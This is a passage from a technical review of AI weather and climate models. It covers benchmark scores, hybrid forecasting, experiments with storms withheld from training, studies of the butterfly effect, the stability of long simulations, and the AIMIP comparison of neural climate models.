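| Aurora | 42.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 62.1 |
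| GraphCast | 42.4 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.1 | 55.6 | 34.9 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| Spherical Fourier neural operator | 38.0 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 58.6 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 23.5 | 54.4 |
| GFS | 26.8 | 35.2 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 41.7 |

The overall column uses only the ten quantities common to all four kinds of event. GFS, the one physics-based model, comes last, although it solves the equations the tests are derived from. Part of the reason is that the neural models started from ERA5, which is also the reference. When Wang and colleagues scored GFS against its own analyses, its score rose only to 30.3. For heat, cold and rain, however, the scores are calculated point by point, so the double penalty applies to them as it does to RMSE. The ranking also closely follows ordinary field errors (rank correlation 0.89). The benchmark therefore mainly measures the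 accuracy of a forecast's derived quantities, and a model can score well even if its variables are inconsistent with one another.

In the rain events, GraphCast best predicted the amount of water vapour, and FengWu best predicted its transport and convergence. For Tropical Cyclone Mearí, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% in each of 15 fields, but their structure scores differed by 9.5 points.

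### Whether probabilistic models do better

Training a model to produce ensembles rewards blurring less, so its individual forecasts should look more like real weather. The evidence mostly supports this for fine detail. Zhong and colleagues found that FuXi-Extreme, which uses a diffusion model to sharpen FuXi's forecasts, beat both FuXi and HRES on two detection scores for extreme rain, wind and temperature. Bris also has ensemble versions, one trained with a loss that also covers the energy at each scale, and Pasquini and colleagues report that this approach improves the fine structure.

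A forecast with realistic energy can still have unrealistic shapes. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about a study of GenCast's ensembles, describes a texture like television static where the core of the jet stream should have sharp filaments. Jin-Ho Yoon, the study's corresponding author, says the variety within such ensembles is "limited by statistical properties rather than grounded in physical law".

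Neither benchmark settles the question. Kasteleyn and colleagues tested no ensemble models but plan to add them. FourCastNet 3, which Nvidia designed for ensembles, has the lowest score of any neural model in the test by Wang and colleagues, but point-by-point scoring puts any single sharp forecast at a disadvantage.

### Hybrid forecasts

Neural models tend to be better on where a weather system will go, and physics-based models on how strong it will be. Hybrid systems try to keep both advantages. One approach, spectral nudging, steers a physics-based model towards a neural forecast while it runs. In simplified form,

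dx/dt = F(x) + (1/τ) · L(x_neural − x)

where F is the rate of change from the physics-based model and L is a filter that keeps only the longest waves. The time τ sets how strongly the neural forecast pulls. For short waves the last term is zero, so the equations alone create the fronts and rain bands.

Husain and colleagues (2025) nudged Canada's global model towards GraphCast in this way. The model's skill improved, and it kept its fine detail and full set of physical variables. Su and colleagues (2026) did the same with a Chinese global model and FuXi. The nudged model combined FuXi's skill in predicting circulation, rain patterns and cyclone tracks with its own skill in predicting the intensity of rain and cyclones.

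A neural forecast can also supply the weather at the edges of a regional physics-based model. Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for the July 2023 floods in northern China, using Pangu-Weather instead of GFS. Useful forecasts of areas with more than 400 mm of rain then reached 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days with GFS. This result comes from a single event chosen for its severity.

The other approach corrects a physics-based forecast after it has run, by training a network on past forecasts and what followed. The reported gains are large:

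- Badrinath and colleagues (2023) cut the rainfall RMSE of a regional model by 13–16%, worth more than a day of lead time, with the best results on extreme events.
- Jahan and colleagues (2025) cut the RMSE of wind gusts in the north-eastern United States by 47%.
- During the 2022 Winter Olympics near Beijing, Sun and colleagues (2024) reduced HRES's errors in mountainous terrain by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed.

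Messori and colleagues, who review all these studies, judge hybrids to be among the easiest ways to improve operational forecasts of extremes. They also call for independent tests beyond the regions and events the developers studied. Most of these studies compared hybrids with raw physics-based output, so the gain over the corrected forecasts that weather services usually issue is smaller. In mountains, part of the gain over raw output may be just a height correction.

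Learned corrections can still fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. If the neural forecast has the large-scale pattern wrong, nudging pulls the physics-based model towards the same mistake.

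## Controlled experiments with withheld storms and artificial weather

Forecasts of past weather test a network only on events that happened, and it is often unclear whether those events resembled anything in the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by withholding one kind of storm from training and then testing the network on it, or by starting the network from a state that never occurred and comparing its response with theory.

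### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, withheld strong storms from FourCastNet, an early neural model that moves 20 atmospheric variables forward six hours at a time. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They measured a cyclone's strength by the sea-level pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015:

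- the full record;
- the record without any moment when pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere within 30° of the equator, which removes a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above;
- a control of the same reduced size and seasonal mix, which keeps all the strong cyclones and drops other moments at random;
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

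They trained five networks on each version of the training data, each from different random starting weights. Training all 25 took about 700 GPU-days. They tested the networks on the 20 storms of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Nearly all forecasts from the networks trained on the full record and the control record predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on those networks would have expected a Category 3 storm.

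The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones deepened it for about a day and then stopped deepening it near 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, it was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, and the networks weakened it. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and were about to blow up.

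These networks forecast global and tropical weather, storm tracks and weaker cyclones about as well as the networks trained on the full record, so a scorecard would not have revealed the fault. The control networks did well on Category 5 storms, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause.

The experiment is harsher than most real cases, however, because the networks had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5, while the next unprecedented storm will probably exceed the record by much less. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

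If the result carries over, it limits one of the main attractions of fast neural ensembles. Thousands of runs can reduce the sampling error in the estimated odds of a rare storm only if the network can produce storms stronger than those it trained on. Sun and colleagues suggest generating such storms with a physics-based model and adding them to the training data. Neural forecasts could identify the simulations most likely to become extreme, so that the physics-based model's computing time goes to those.

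### Transfer between oceans

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms in the middle latitudes often reach such values. These storms didn't help, probably because they are a different kind of storm. Tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water and have their strongest winds close to the centre, whereas winter storms are driven by temperature contrasts between air masses and often combine low pressure with modest winds.

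Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms, and those trained without strong western Pacific storms, forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the ocean whose strong storms had been withheld, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from that ocean did as well as those trained on the full record. They did worse on the rest, perhaps because they had trained on fewer intense storms overall. Sun and colleagues found this transfer surprising, since a network can infer a storm's location from the input fields and could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

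### Balance around the centre of a storm

The forecasts also had a fault that was unrelated to the missing data. Around a tropical cyclone, above the lowest kilometre or so, the pull towards low pressure nearly balances the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, z is the height of a pressure surface, and g and f are as in the geostrophic formula. For a 50 m/s wind 50 km from the centre at 20° latitude, the centrifugal term V²/r is about twenty times the rotation term f · V.

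The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance at all distances from the centre, but FourCastNet's storms violated it within about 200 km, where the wind implied by the pressure field peaked too far out. The networks trained on the full record satisfied the balance no better than those trained without strong cyclones, within the uncertainty, although they forecast the storms' strength far better. A network can therefore get a storm's central pressure roughly right even when the winds around it are inconsistent with the pressure field. This also means that adding the balance to the training loss might not fix the failure on unseen storms.

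### The missing wing of the Lorenz butterfly

Networks had shown the same pull back towards their training data in a much simpler system. Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, used three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a crude imitation of atmospheric convection:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz

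With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the Lorenz system is chaotic, and its trajectory traces a shape like a butterfly's two wings. The same equations govern both wings, so a network that had learned them from data on one wing could forecast motion on the other.

Small networks trained on both wings forecast one step ahead with errors below about 0.03 in normalised units. Networks trained on one wing had errors of about 0.7 in the other, so large that their forecasts there bore little relation to the real system. Forecasts started in the missing wing went straight back to the wing in the training data and stayed there. When Scher and Messori removed only the tip of a wing, errors there were about ten times larger than elsewhere, but long runs still filled in the tip. A network may therefore still work slightly outside its training data but fail far outside it.

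They also took a network trained on both wings and, in each layer, froze the 20 neurons whose output varied least in the left wing. Forecasts in the left wing hardly changed, while errors in the right wing rose sharply. The network had learned something closer to a separate rule for each wing than to a single rule for the whole system.

Scher and Messori got the opposite result with a different Lorenz system, which has 40 variables arranged in a ring, each responding to its neighbours. They removed all states with certain combinations of wave strengths from the training data, and the network forecast those states as well as any others. This is probably because the network applied the same weights at every point of the ring. A pattern that is new as a whole may consist of pieces that appeared in the training data in other states or at other places, and the same could be true of the atmosphere.

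Scher and Messori also gave their networks an extra input, a slowly changing external condition that stood in for greenhouse gases. Networks trained on a narrow range of this condition did badly outside that range, often worse than networks without the extra input. In the ring system, training on a wider range let some networks extend the condition's effect to new values.

### Dubai, April 2024

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how neural models forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 and caused insured losses of about US$3 billion. In ERA5, an area 100 km square around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on 16 April. The most it had received in any 12 hours of the models' training data was 33 mm.

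Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted peak rainfall of more than 50 mm, in the right place and within 12 hours of the right time. They underestimated the three-day total by about 10% and 15%, respectively. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm. FuXi predicted the storm five days ahead but with only about 25 mm of rain, while its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the case shows that neural models can perform about as well as a physical model on such an event, but not that they perform better.

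Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a network could forecast heavier rain than a place has ever had. It could learn from weaker storms in the same place (extrapolation), or from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way (translocation). The Dubai storm was an ordinary mid-latitude cyclone in an unusual position. Its southerly wind and humidity were each near the top of the local range, and together they produced a northward transport of moisture that was unprecedented there. But the training data held many cyclones of the same type between 20°N and 50°N with as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

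Testing translocation directly would have required retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms outside the Dubai area, which was too expensive. Instead, the model was fine-tuned on data altered so that rainfall in those storms never exceeded 30 mm in 12 hours, while Dubai's own data stayed the same. The fine-tuned model's rainfall forecast for April 2024 fell to slightly more than 30 mm, although its winds and pressures were still right. Its average errors in 72 other forecasts from 2024 barely changed, and its rainfall in the tropics, where the data were unaltered, also stayed about the same.

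This is good evidence that GraphCast does not rely only on Dubai's own history, since that history was unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the network cannot extrapolate, because fine-tuning on capped rainfall trains the network to predict 30 mm for storms that should have brought 80 mm, rather than just withholding heavy storms. A network that had never trained on heavy storms might behave differently, so the FourCastNet experiment, which did withhold them, is better evidence about extrapolation.

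Sun and colleagues also traced GraphCast's predicted rain at Dubai back through the network to its inputs. Even for a six-hour forecast, inputs from all over the globe had some influence, in a pattern that matched the lines of the model's mesh. They suggest that these long-range connections may help GraphCast learn from distant storms. Translocation doesn't need them, though, because GraphCast uses the same small networks at every node, so whatever it learns from a storm over Florida is also available over the Persian Gulf.

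A further check covered rain that was extreme for the whole hemisphere. For the five heaviest cyclone rainfalls of 2020–2023 (roughly 90–100 mm in 12 hours), GraphCast's five-day forecasts predicted 30–60 mm, although it had trained on heavier cases. Sun and colleagues attribute the low forecasts to both the rarity of such events and smoothing. FuXi's much better one-day forecast for Dubai supports the smoothing explanation. The five events were also selected because they turned out extreme, and even a perfect forecast of the mean would be too low for such events.

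### Weather that never happened

Researchers withhold data from training to test how far a network can extrapolate, and start it from artificial states to test whether it responds to a disturbance as the atmosphere would. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four experiments of the second kind on Pangu-Weather, which has no physical laws built into it.

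They began with the average state of a season, x̄, which is smoother than any real day. A network N would normally turn this state into something else within a day, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

The atmosphere then stays at x̄ unless there is a disturbance in the starting state or a constant push f. None of the disturbances had an immediate global effect. Hakim and Masanam had expected that they would, because nothing in the training enforces the physical limit on how fast the effects of a local disturbance can spread.

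**Tropical heating.** This experiment warmed the air near the equator, around 120°E, by 0.1 °C per day. Theory predicts winds blowing in along the equator, a pair of cyclonic gyres on either side of it near the western end of the heating, and a train of waves curving into the middle latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced all three. After 20 days the waves had changed the height of the 500 hPa surface by more than 100 m in places.

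In one test of Pangu-Weather, researchers lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m at one spot at 40°N and changed nothing else, so the winds did not match the new pressure pattern. In the atmosphere, air should first flow towards the low and then turn until it circles it. After one hour, the model's winds blew inwards at about 5 m/s. After three hours they had reached 10 m/s and turned clockwise. After six hours they blew almost parallel to the height contours, and the low was only 58 m deep. At the equator, where the Earth's rotation does not deflect horizontal winds, the air flowed straight to the centre and turned much more slowly.

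In winter, an upper-level trough off Japan set off a surface cyclone to its east. By the fourth day the trough was directly above the cyclone, as it is in a mature storm. Smaller cyclones resembling polar lows formed behind the main cyclone. The same disturbance in summer produced a much weaker storm.

**Seeded hurricanes.** They placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic in average late-summer conditions. Lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not strengthen, while deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. This agrees with the view that a hurricane needs an initial disturbance of a minimum strength. Stronger storms also curved further north, as theory predicts. When they removed all water vapour, the low that had grown fastest died away, even though Pangu-Weather does not explicitly calculate the heat released by condensation.

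These results are hard to explain if the network only matches weather maps to similar ones in its training data, because no day in ERA5 looks like a seasonal average with one local disturbance. They are weaker evidence that the responses are the right size. Hakim and Masanam compared the responses with theory and earlier studies but did not run a physics-based model on the same cases, so it is still unclear whether the waves should be 100 m. The hurricanes grew to strengths that are common in ERA5, so Pangu-Weather's success in forming them is compatible with FourCastNet's failure to forecast storms stronger than those in its training data.

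### The butterfly effect

The butterfly effect is a stronger property than sensitivity to the starting state. If errors double every τ days, whatever their size, a forecast that starts with error e₀ becomes useless, at some error E, after

T = τ · log₂(E / e₀)

Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors at small scales grow much faster than large ones. Each reduction in the starting error then adds less forecast time than the one before, and the range of useful forecasts approaches a fixed limit of about two weeks. If errors of every size instead doubled in about a day, as today's do, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would add ten days of useful forecast, and repeating the improvement would add ten more, without limit.

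Simulations on fine grids suggest how tiny differences in the atmosphere grow to affect the whole planet. The differences first grow in thunderstorms and rain, where they completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The disturbed air then spreads outwards from the storms and adjusts to the Earth's rotation, and the differences reach the scale of weather systems and finally of the whole planet. The evidence comes from physics-based models because observing this directly would take two nearly identical Earths.

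Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model developed by the German weather service and a Max Planck institute. Each model made two sets of five forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day with many thunderstorms over North America. In the first set, the starting states differed as much as ECMWF's current uncertainty about the atmosphere. In the second, the differences were a thousand times smaller. Selz and Craig then calculated the variance of the wind about 9 km up among the five forecasts in each set.

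With realistic starting errors, the spread among Pangu-Weather's forecasts shrank somewhat on the first day, then grew at about the same rate as ICON's. With tiny errors, ICON's spread grew rapidly within hours, while Pangu-Weather's grew as slowly as before. After three days, the variance was about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu-Weather than in ICON, so the wind differences were about 300 times smaller. Someone using Pangu-Weather to estimate the limit of prediction would conclude that there is none. The finest ICON run, on a 2.5 km grid, took 1.3 million processor hours, compared with 16 for Pangu-Weather.

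### Six neural models and a numerical artefact

In June 2026, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six neural models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looking for six signs of the effect. These include fast early growth, a finite limit, and growth in rainy areas, at small scales, and through converging and diverging air. ICON showed all six qualitatively, even on an 80 km grid, where it was about as smooth as most of the neural models. None of the neural models did. The table gives the two signs most relevant to predictability. The limit is the time the spread takes to reach a quarter of its final level as the starting differences become very small.

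| Model | Processor | Fast growth of tiny errors | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON (20–80 km grids) | CPU | yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather | GPU or CPU | no | none |
| Aurora | GPU | no | none |
| FourCastNet 2 | GPU | weak | unclear |
| FourCastNet 2 | CPU | no | none |
| NeuralGCM | GPU | yes | about 17 days |
| NeuralGCM | CPU | no | none |
| GraphCast | GPU | yes | about 15 days |
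| GraphCast | CPU | yes, but weaker | about 17 days |
| GenCast | GPU | weak | unclear |

The early growth of tiny differences in FourCastNet 2 (the spherical Fourier neural operator) and NeuralGCM disappeared when the same networks ran on a CPU. GPUs usually run these networks at reduced numerical precision, and the rounding errors were larger than the differences under study. The resulting noise covered the globe evenly instead of concentrating in areas of rain. So the predictability limits of 15 or 17 days that these models seemed to have came mainly from rounding errors.

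Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. Every analysis contains errors as large as today's uncertainty about the atmosphere, so a network never trains on two states close enough to show how tiny errors grow. It can learn at best how errors of today's size behave. This would explain the similar results from very different designs, including NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of motion but trains on the same data.

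### A flaw or a by-product of accuracy

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained networks to forecast the weather backwards in time. This does not work with the equations of physics, because friction and mixing destroy information and a reversed simulation amplifies small errors until it blows up. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless made useful backward forecasts out to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts.

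They attribute both oddities to coarse-graining, meaning that the training data leave out fast and small processes. They tested this on another Lorenz system, in which 8 slow variables stand for the large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained twelve networks with the same design and squared-error loss, varying the length of the time step and whether the data included the fast variables.

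Networks trained on the slow variables alone, with long steps, behaved like neural weather models. Their forecasts were accurate, their backward forecasts worked, and tiny errors grew no faster than large ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the simulator's own time step showed error growth much like the butterfly effect, and their backward forecasts blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

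Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network can learn the average influence of small processes on large ones without inheriting the errors those processes generate. On this view, the missing butterfly effect is partly why neural forecasts are so good. They also trained networks on coarse data from the Lorenz system and a simplified climate model. These networks lacked the effect too, although neither system involves observations or analysis errors. That counts against Selz and Craig's explanation, at least as a complete one. Training on squared error doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since networks trained that way showed rapid error growth when the data were complete.

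The evidence from a real weather model is harder to interpret. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network, in which tiny errors grew slowly, but for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, in which they grew almost as in ICON. But a ten-day forecast takes 240 steps with the 1-hour network and 10 with the 24-hour one, so the 1-hour network's own errors have far more chances to build up, regardless of what the training data left out. The fast growth wasn't concentrated in rainy areas, and at the smallest scales it exceeded what is physically possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

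### Using neural models to study predictability

A more radical possibility is that the neural models are right and the two-week limit is wrong. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting states from which GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. They ran a forecast, measured its error against ERA5, traced the error back through the network to the starting state, adjusted that state slightly and repeated this many times. They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, with a 1° version of GraphCast.

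Adjusting the initial conditions reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases with a longer search, forecasts of the 500 hPa height stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an analysis. Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale weather is predictable for at least that long, and that the small-scale error growth missing from neural models may matter little for large scales.

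This method uses the future weather to choose the starting state, so it is not a forecasting method, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. It also cannot separate errors in ERA5 from adjustments that compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, which suggests that much of the gain is specific to GraphCast. Both networks also lack the butterfly effect. A long, accurate run shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather from an adjusted starting state, but the real atmosphere might end up somewhere different two weeks after the same start. A stronger test would be to run the adjusted states in a fine-grid physics-based model, which Vonich and Hakim list as future work.

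The dispute matters little for today's forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, and neural models handle the growth of present-day errors fairly well. Possible exceptions are days when thunderstorms over North America or a decaying hurricane disturb the weather far downstream.

Neural models alone are poorly suited to research on the limits of prediction, because their answers depend on the training data, the time step and even the processor. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question. One remedy would be to train a network on physics-based ensembles that start from tiny differences, but the network would then reproduce the physics-based model's butterfly effect and add no independent evidence. Hakim and Masanam suggest a safer approach, which is to screen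 many ideas with neural models, using little computing, and then test the promising ones with a physics-based model.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Random tiny errors hardly grow in most neural models, but carefully chosen ones can steer a forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) reports that changing less than 0.1% of the input to GenCast, within normal measurement noise, could create a false extreme event in the forecast or hide a real one. Even under ideal conditions, checks caught fewer than 3.1% of the changes. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that small changes to the starting conditions could shift neural forecasts markedly. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the model, and they altered the finished analysis rather than the raw observations. A real attacker would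 have to get the changes through the quality checks and 4D-Var, which weigh each observation against many others.

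## Simulations of the past four decades

A simulation of 1979 to 2024 with six-hour steps takes more than a thousand times as many steps as a 15-day forecast, so an error too small to matter in the forecast can ruin the simulation. If a network makes the air 0.001 °C too warm at every step, the error is only 0.04 °C after ten days but 1.5 °C after a year. Errors that grow in proportion to their size are worse. If each step enlarges a false pattern by 1%, the pattern is about 50% larger after ten days and about four trillion times as large after two years.

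Chaos only replaces one realistic state of the weather with another, so it does not harm a climate simulation the way instability does. An unstable run leaves the range of possible weather, and the network then has to continue from states unlike any in its training data.

### How weather models fail in long runs

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, simulated two years with each of eight weather models and looked for three kinds of failure. In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially. In a loss of seasons, the large-scale fields stray further from the normal values for the date than they do in ERA5. In the third, waves shorter than 400 km develop more energy than they have in ERA5. The table gives the number of days before each failure in near-surface temperature, with a dash where that failure did not occur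 within two years.

| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Excess fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | – |
| Spherical Fourier neural operator | – | – | – |
| DLESyM | – | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | – | 126 | – |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

GraphCast and AIFS forecast the weather three days ahead better than Pangu-Weather, but they blew up. Pangu-Weather settled into a single unchanging state, probably because its inputs don't include the date. Different variables failed at very different times. In AIFS, the 500 hPa height blew up near the poles after 21 days, while the near-surface wind lasted the full two years.

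In GraphCast and AIFS, the trouble began at small scales and spread to larger ones. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, had attributed this to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn large patterns better than small ones. Errors in the small patterns then contaminate the rest. That explanation didn't fit GraphCast, because its spectral bias stayed constant during the run.

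Lehmann and colleagues also added random noise, as strong as each variable's natural variation, to the starting states. Aurora and the spherical Fourier neural operator removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Aurora did so even when the starting state was a picture of a cat. In GraphCast, the error grew exponentially. Stable networks seem to pull an implausible state back towards the kind of weather they trained on. This tendency keeps long runs stable, but it may also be why FourCastNet weakened hurricanes stronger than any in its training data.

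### What made long runs stable

To find out which design choices matter, Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and the neural operator many times, changing one thing at a time. Most changes had little effect. Aurora stayed stable with 3 pressure levels instead of 13, and without any map of land and mountains. Four things did matter:

- the date as an input;
- skip connections, which carry detail directly from early layers to late ones;
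- training the network to predict the next state rather than the change from the current one;
- enough parameters.

Predicting changes does not make every model worse. The small Aurora blew up after 72 days when it predicted changes, but the neural operator improved, perhaps because it has a direct connection from input to output. GraphCast and AIFS both predict changes, which might explain their blow-ups, but Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain them to test this.

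When Aurora and AIFS were started from a January state labelled as 1 June, both drifted to June temperatures within days. An input that contains only the date can therefore control the simulated climate.

Short-range accuracy was a poor guide to how the models behaved in long simulations. Removing the skip connections raised the one-step error by only about 5% in the neural operator and 11% in Aurora, but it badly degraded the seasonal cycle in both. Stable models could still be unrealistic. In ten-year runs, Aurora and DLESyM produced milder hot extremes than those in ERA5.

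### ACE2

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was designed as a climate model. It is a spherical Fourier neural operator with 450 million parameters that simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps on a 1° grid with eight vertical layers (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024, *ACE2*). At each step the user supplies the sea surface temperature (SST), sea ice, incoming sunlight and global average carbon dioxide concentration. Over the ocean, the prescribed SST replaces the model's own surface temperature.

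After each ACE2 step, a correction makes the global amounts of dry air and moisture balance exactly, which prevents slow leaks like GraphCast's. The developers trained ACE2 on sequences of only two steps, but they chose the final version by how well its simulations of 1940–2000 matched the reference data. When sea surface temperatures and carbon dioxide repeated the same values every year, the model ran for 1,000 years without drifting. It simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing.

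ACE2 forecasts weather less accurately than GraphCast. Its five-day forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa were about a day and a half behind GraphCast's in skill. The quality of its long runs also varies with the random starting weights used in training. Of four copies trained with different starting weights on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, one reproduced the yearly changes in global temperature much less well than the others.

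### cBottle

cBottle, from Nvidia, cannot blow up in this way because it takes no steps. It is a diffusion model that generates each snapshot of the global atmosphere separately, using the SST and the date as guides. Errors in one snapshot have no effect on the next.

The drawback is that the snapshots have no common history. Real weather persists for days, so a cold spell can make a whole month cold. If a model draws eight independent snapshots a day, their differences largely cancel in the monthly average, and every January comes out much like the last. For the version in the comparison below, the developers therefore linked the noise of successive snapshots:

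xₜ = φ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) · ε, with φ = 2^(−1/λ)

Here xₜ is the starting noise for snapshot t and ε is fresh noise. With λ = 8 snapshots, the correlation halves every 24 hours. The weather therefore changes smoothly, but the formula doesn't make storms move or grow as real ones would.

### One experiment for eight models

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gave eight models from six groups the same task. Henn and colleagues based it on AMIP, an experiment that climate scientists have used since 1989 to compare physics-based atmosphere models. Each model simulates October 1978 to December 2024 five times, and the only inputs that change from year to year are observed sea surface temperature and sea ice. The groups could train only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014, so 2015–2024 serves as a test. The entries were ACE2.1 (a variant of ACE2), cBottle, DLESyM, Monthly Diffusion, ArchesWeather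 and its generative version ArchesWeatherGen, and two versions of NeuralGCM. As a separate test of conditions outside the record, the models also simulated oceans 2 K and 4 K warmer.

The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input, although physics-based models now usually receive it in such experiments. Its concentration rises steadily, so each value occurs only once in the record. A network could use that value to identify the date and then reproduce, say, the El Niño of a particular year that it memorized in training. Global SST has also risen, so a network can still learn the effects of greenhouse gases indirectly, as if the warmer ocean caused them.

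One entry, DLESyM, did not fully comply. It was trained on data up to June 2016, so the first year and a half of its test period is not independent.

### Averages, El Niño and daily weather

Most of the neural models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model from NOAA. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the best of them halved the error in fields such as near-surface temperature.

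The comparison favours the neural models because they trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4's developers did not tune it to ERA5. A referee makes this point in *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”* and adds that a single run of one physics-based model cannot represent them all. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) used five physics-based models with at least ten runs each. Their average land temperatures for 1979–2014 ranged from 0.9 K too cold to 2.8 K too warm, compared with 0.5 K too cold to 0.2 K too warm for the neural models. So the neural advantage does not depend on the choice of GFDL-CM4, though it is still an advantage in matching the data the neural models trained on.

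The response to El Niño is a harder test of cause and effect. Henn and colleagues calculated how much temperature and rain change in each place when the central tropical Pacific warms by one degree. Most neural models matched the ERA5 pattern slightly better than GFDL-CM4 did. This shows that the simulated atmosphere responds realistically to the ocean. It does not show that a neural model could predict an El Niño, because the observed SST supplied to the models already contains it.

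Day-to-day variations were typically 2–10% too weak, except in rainfall, which varied too much in most wet regions. ArchesWeatherGen came closest to ERA5, as might be expected of a model that generates samples rather than averages.

Landsberg and colleagues also measured how much runs of the same model differ in the same month. For land temperature, the variance was 2.37 K² in the five neural models that are not pure diffusion models, 2.84 K² in the physics-based models, and only 0.91 K² in cBottle and Monthly Diffusion. The hottest 1% of months were more than 1 K milder in the five neural models than in the physics-based ones, mostly because their seasonal and other ocean-driven swings were weaker. ERA5 lies between these two groups and is closer to the five neural models. Those neural models vary somewhat too little and would underestimate the full range of possible heat, while the physics-based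 models vary too much and would overestimate it.

### Warming over land

Land north of 60°S warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014 in ERA5. That is about 0.00002 K for each of the roughly 50,000 six-hour steps in the period, while the weather can change the temperature by several degrees in a day. A network can therefore score very well on six-hour forecasts and miss the warming entirely. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking regional thermodynamic trends* that training on short steps does not guarantee correct trends. Even so, in their 37 runs each of ACE2 and NeuralGCM, both models reproduced the extra warming of the Arctic. Their warming high above the tropics was also closer to ERA5 than that of physics-based models. Both underestimated how quickly the hottest day of the year has warmed in the southwestern United States.

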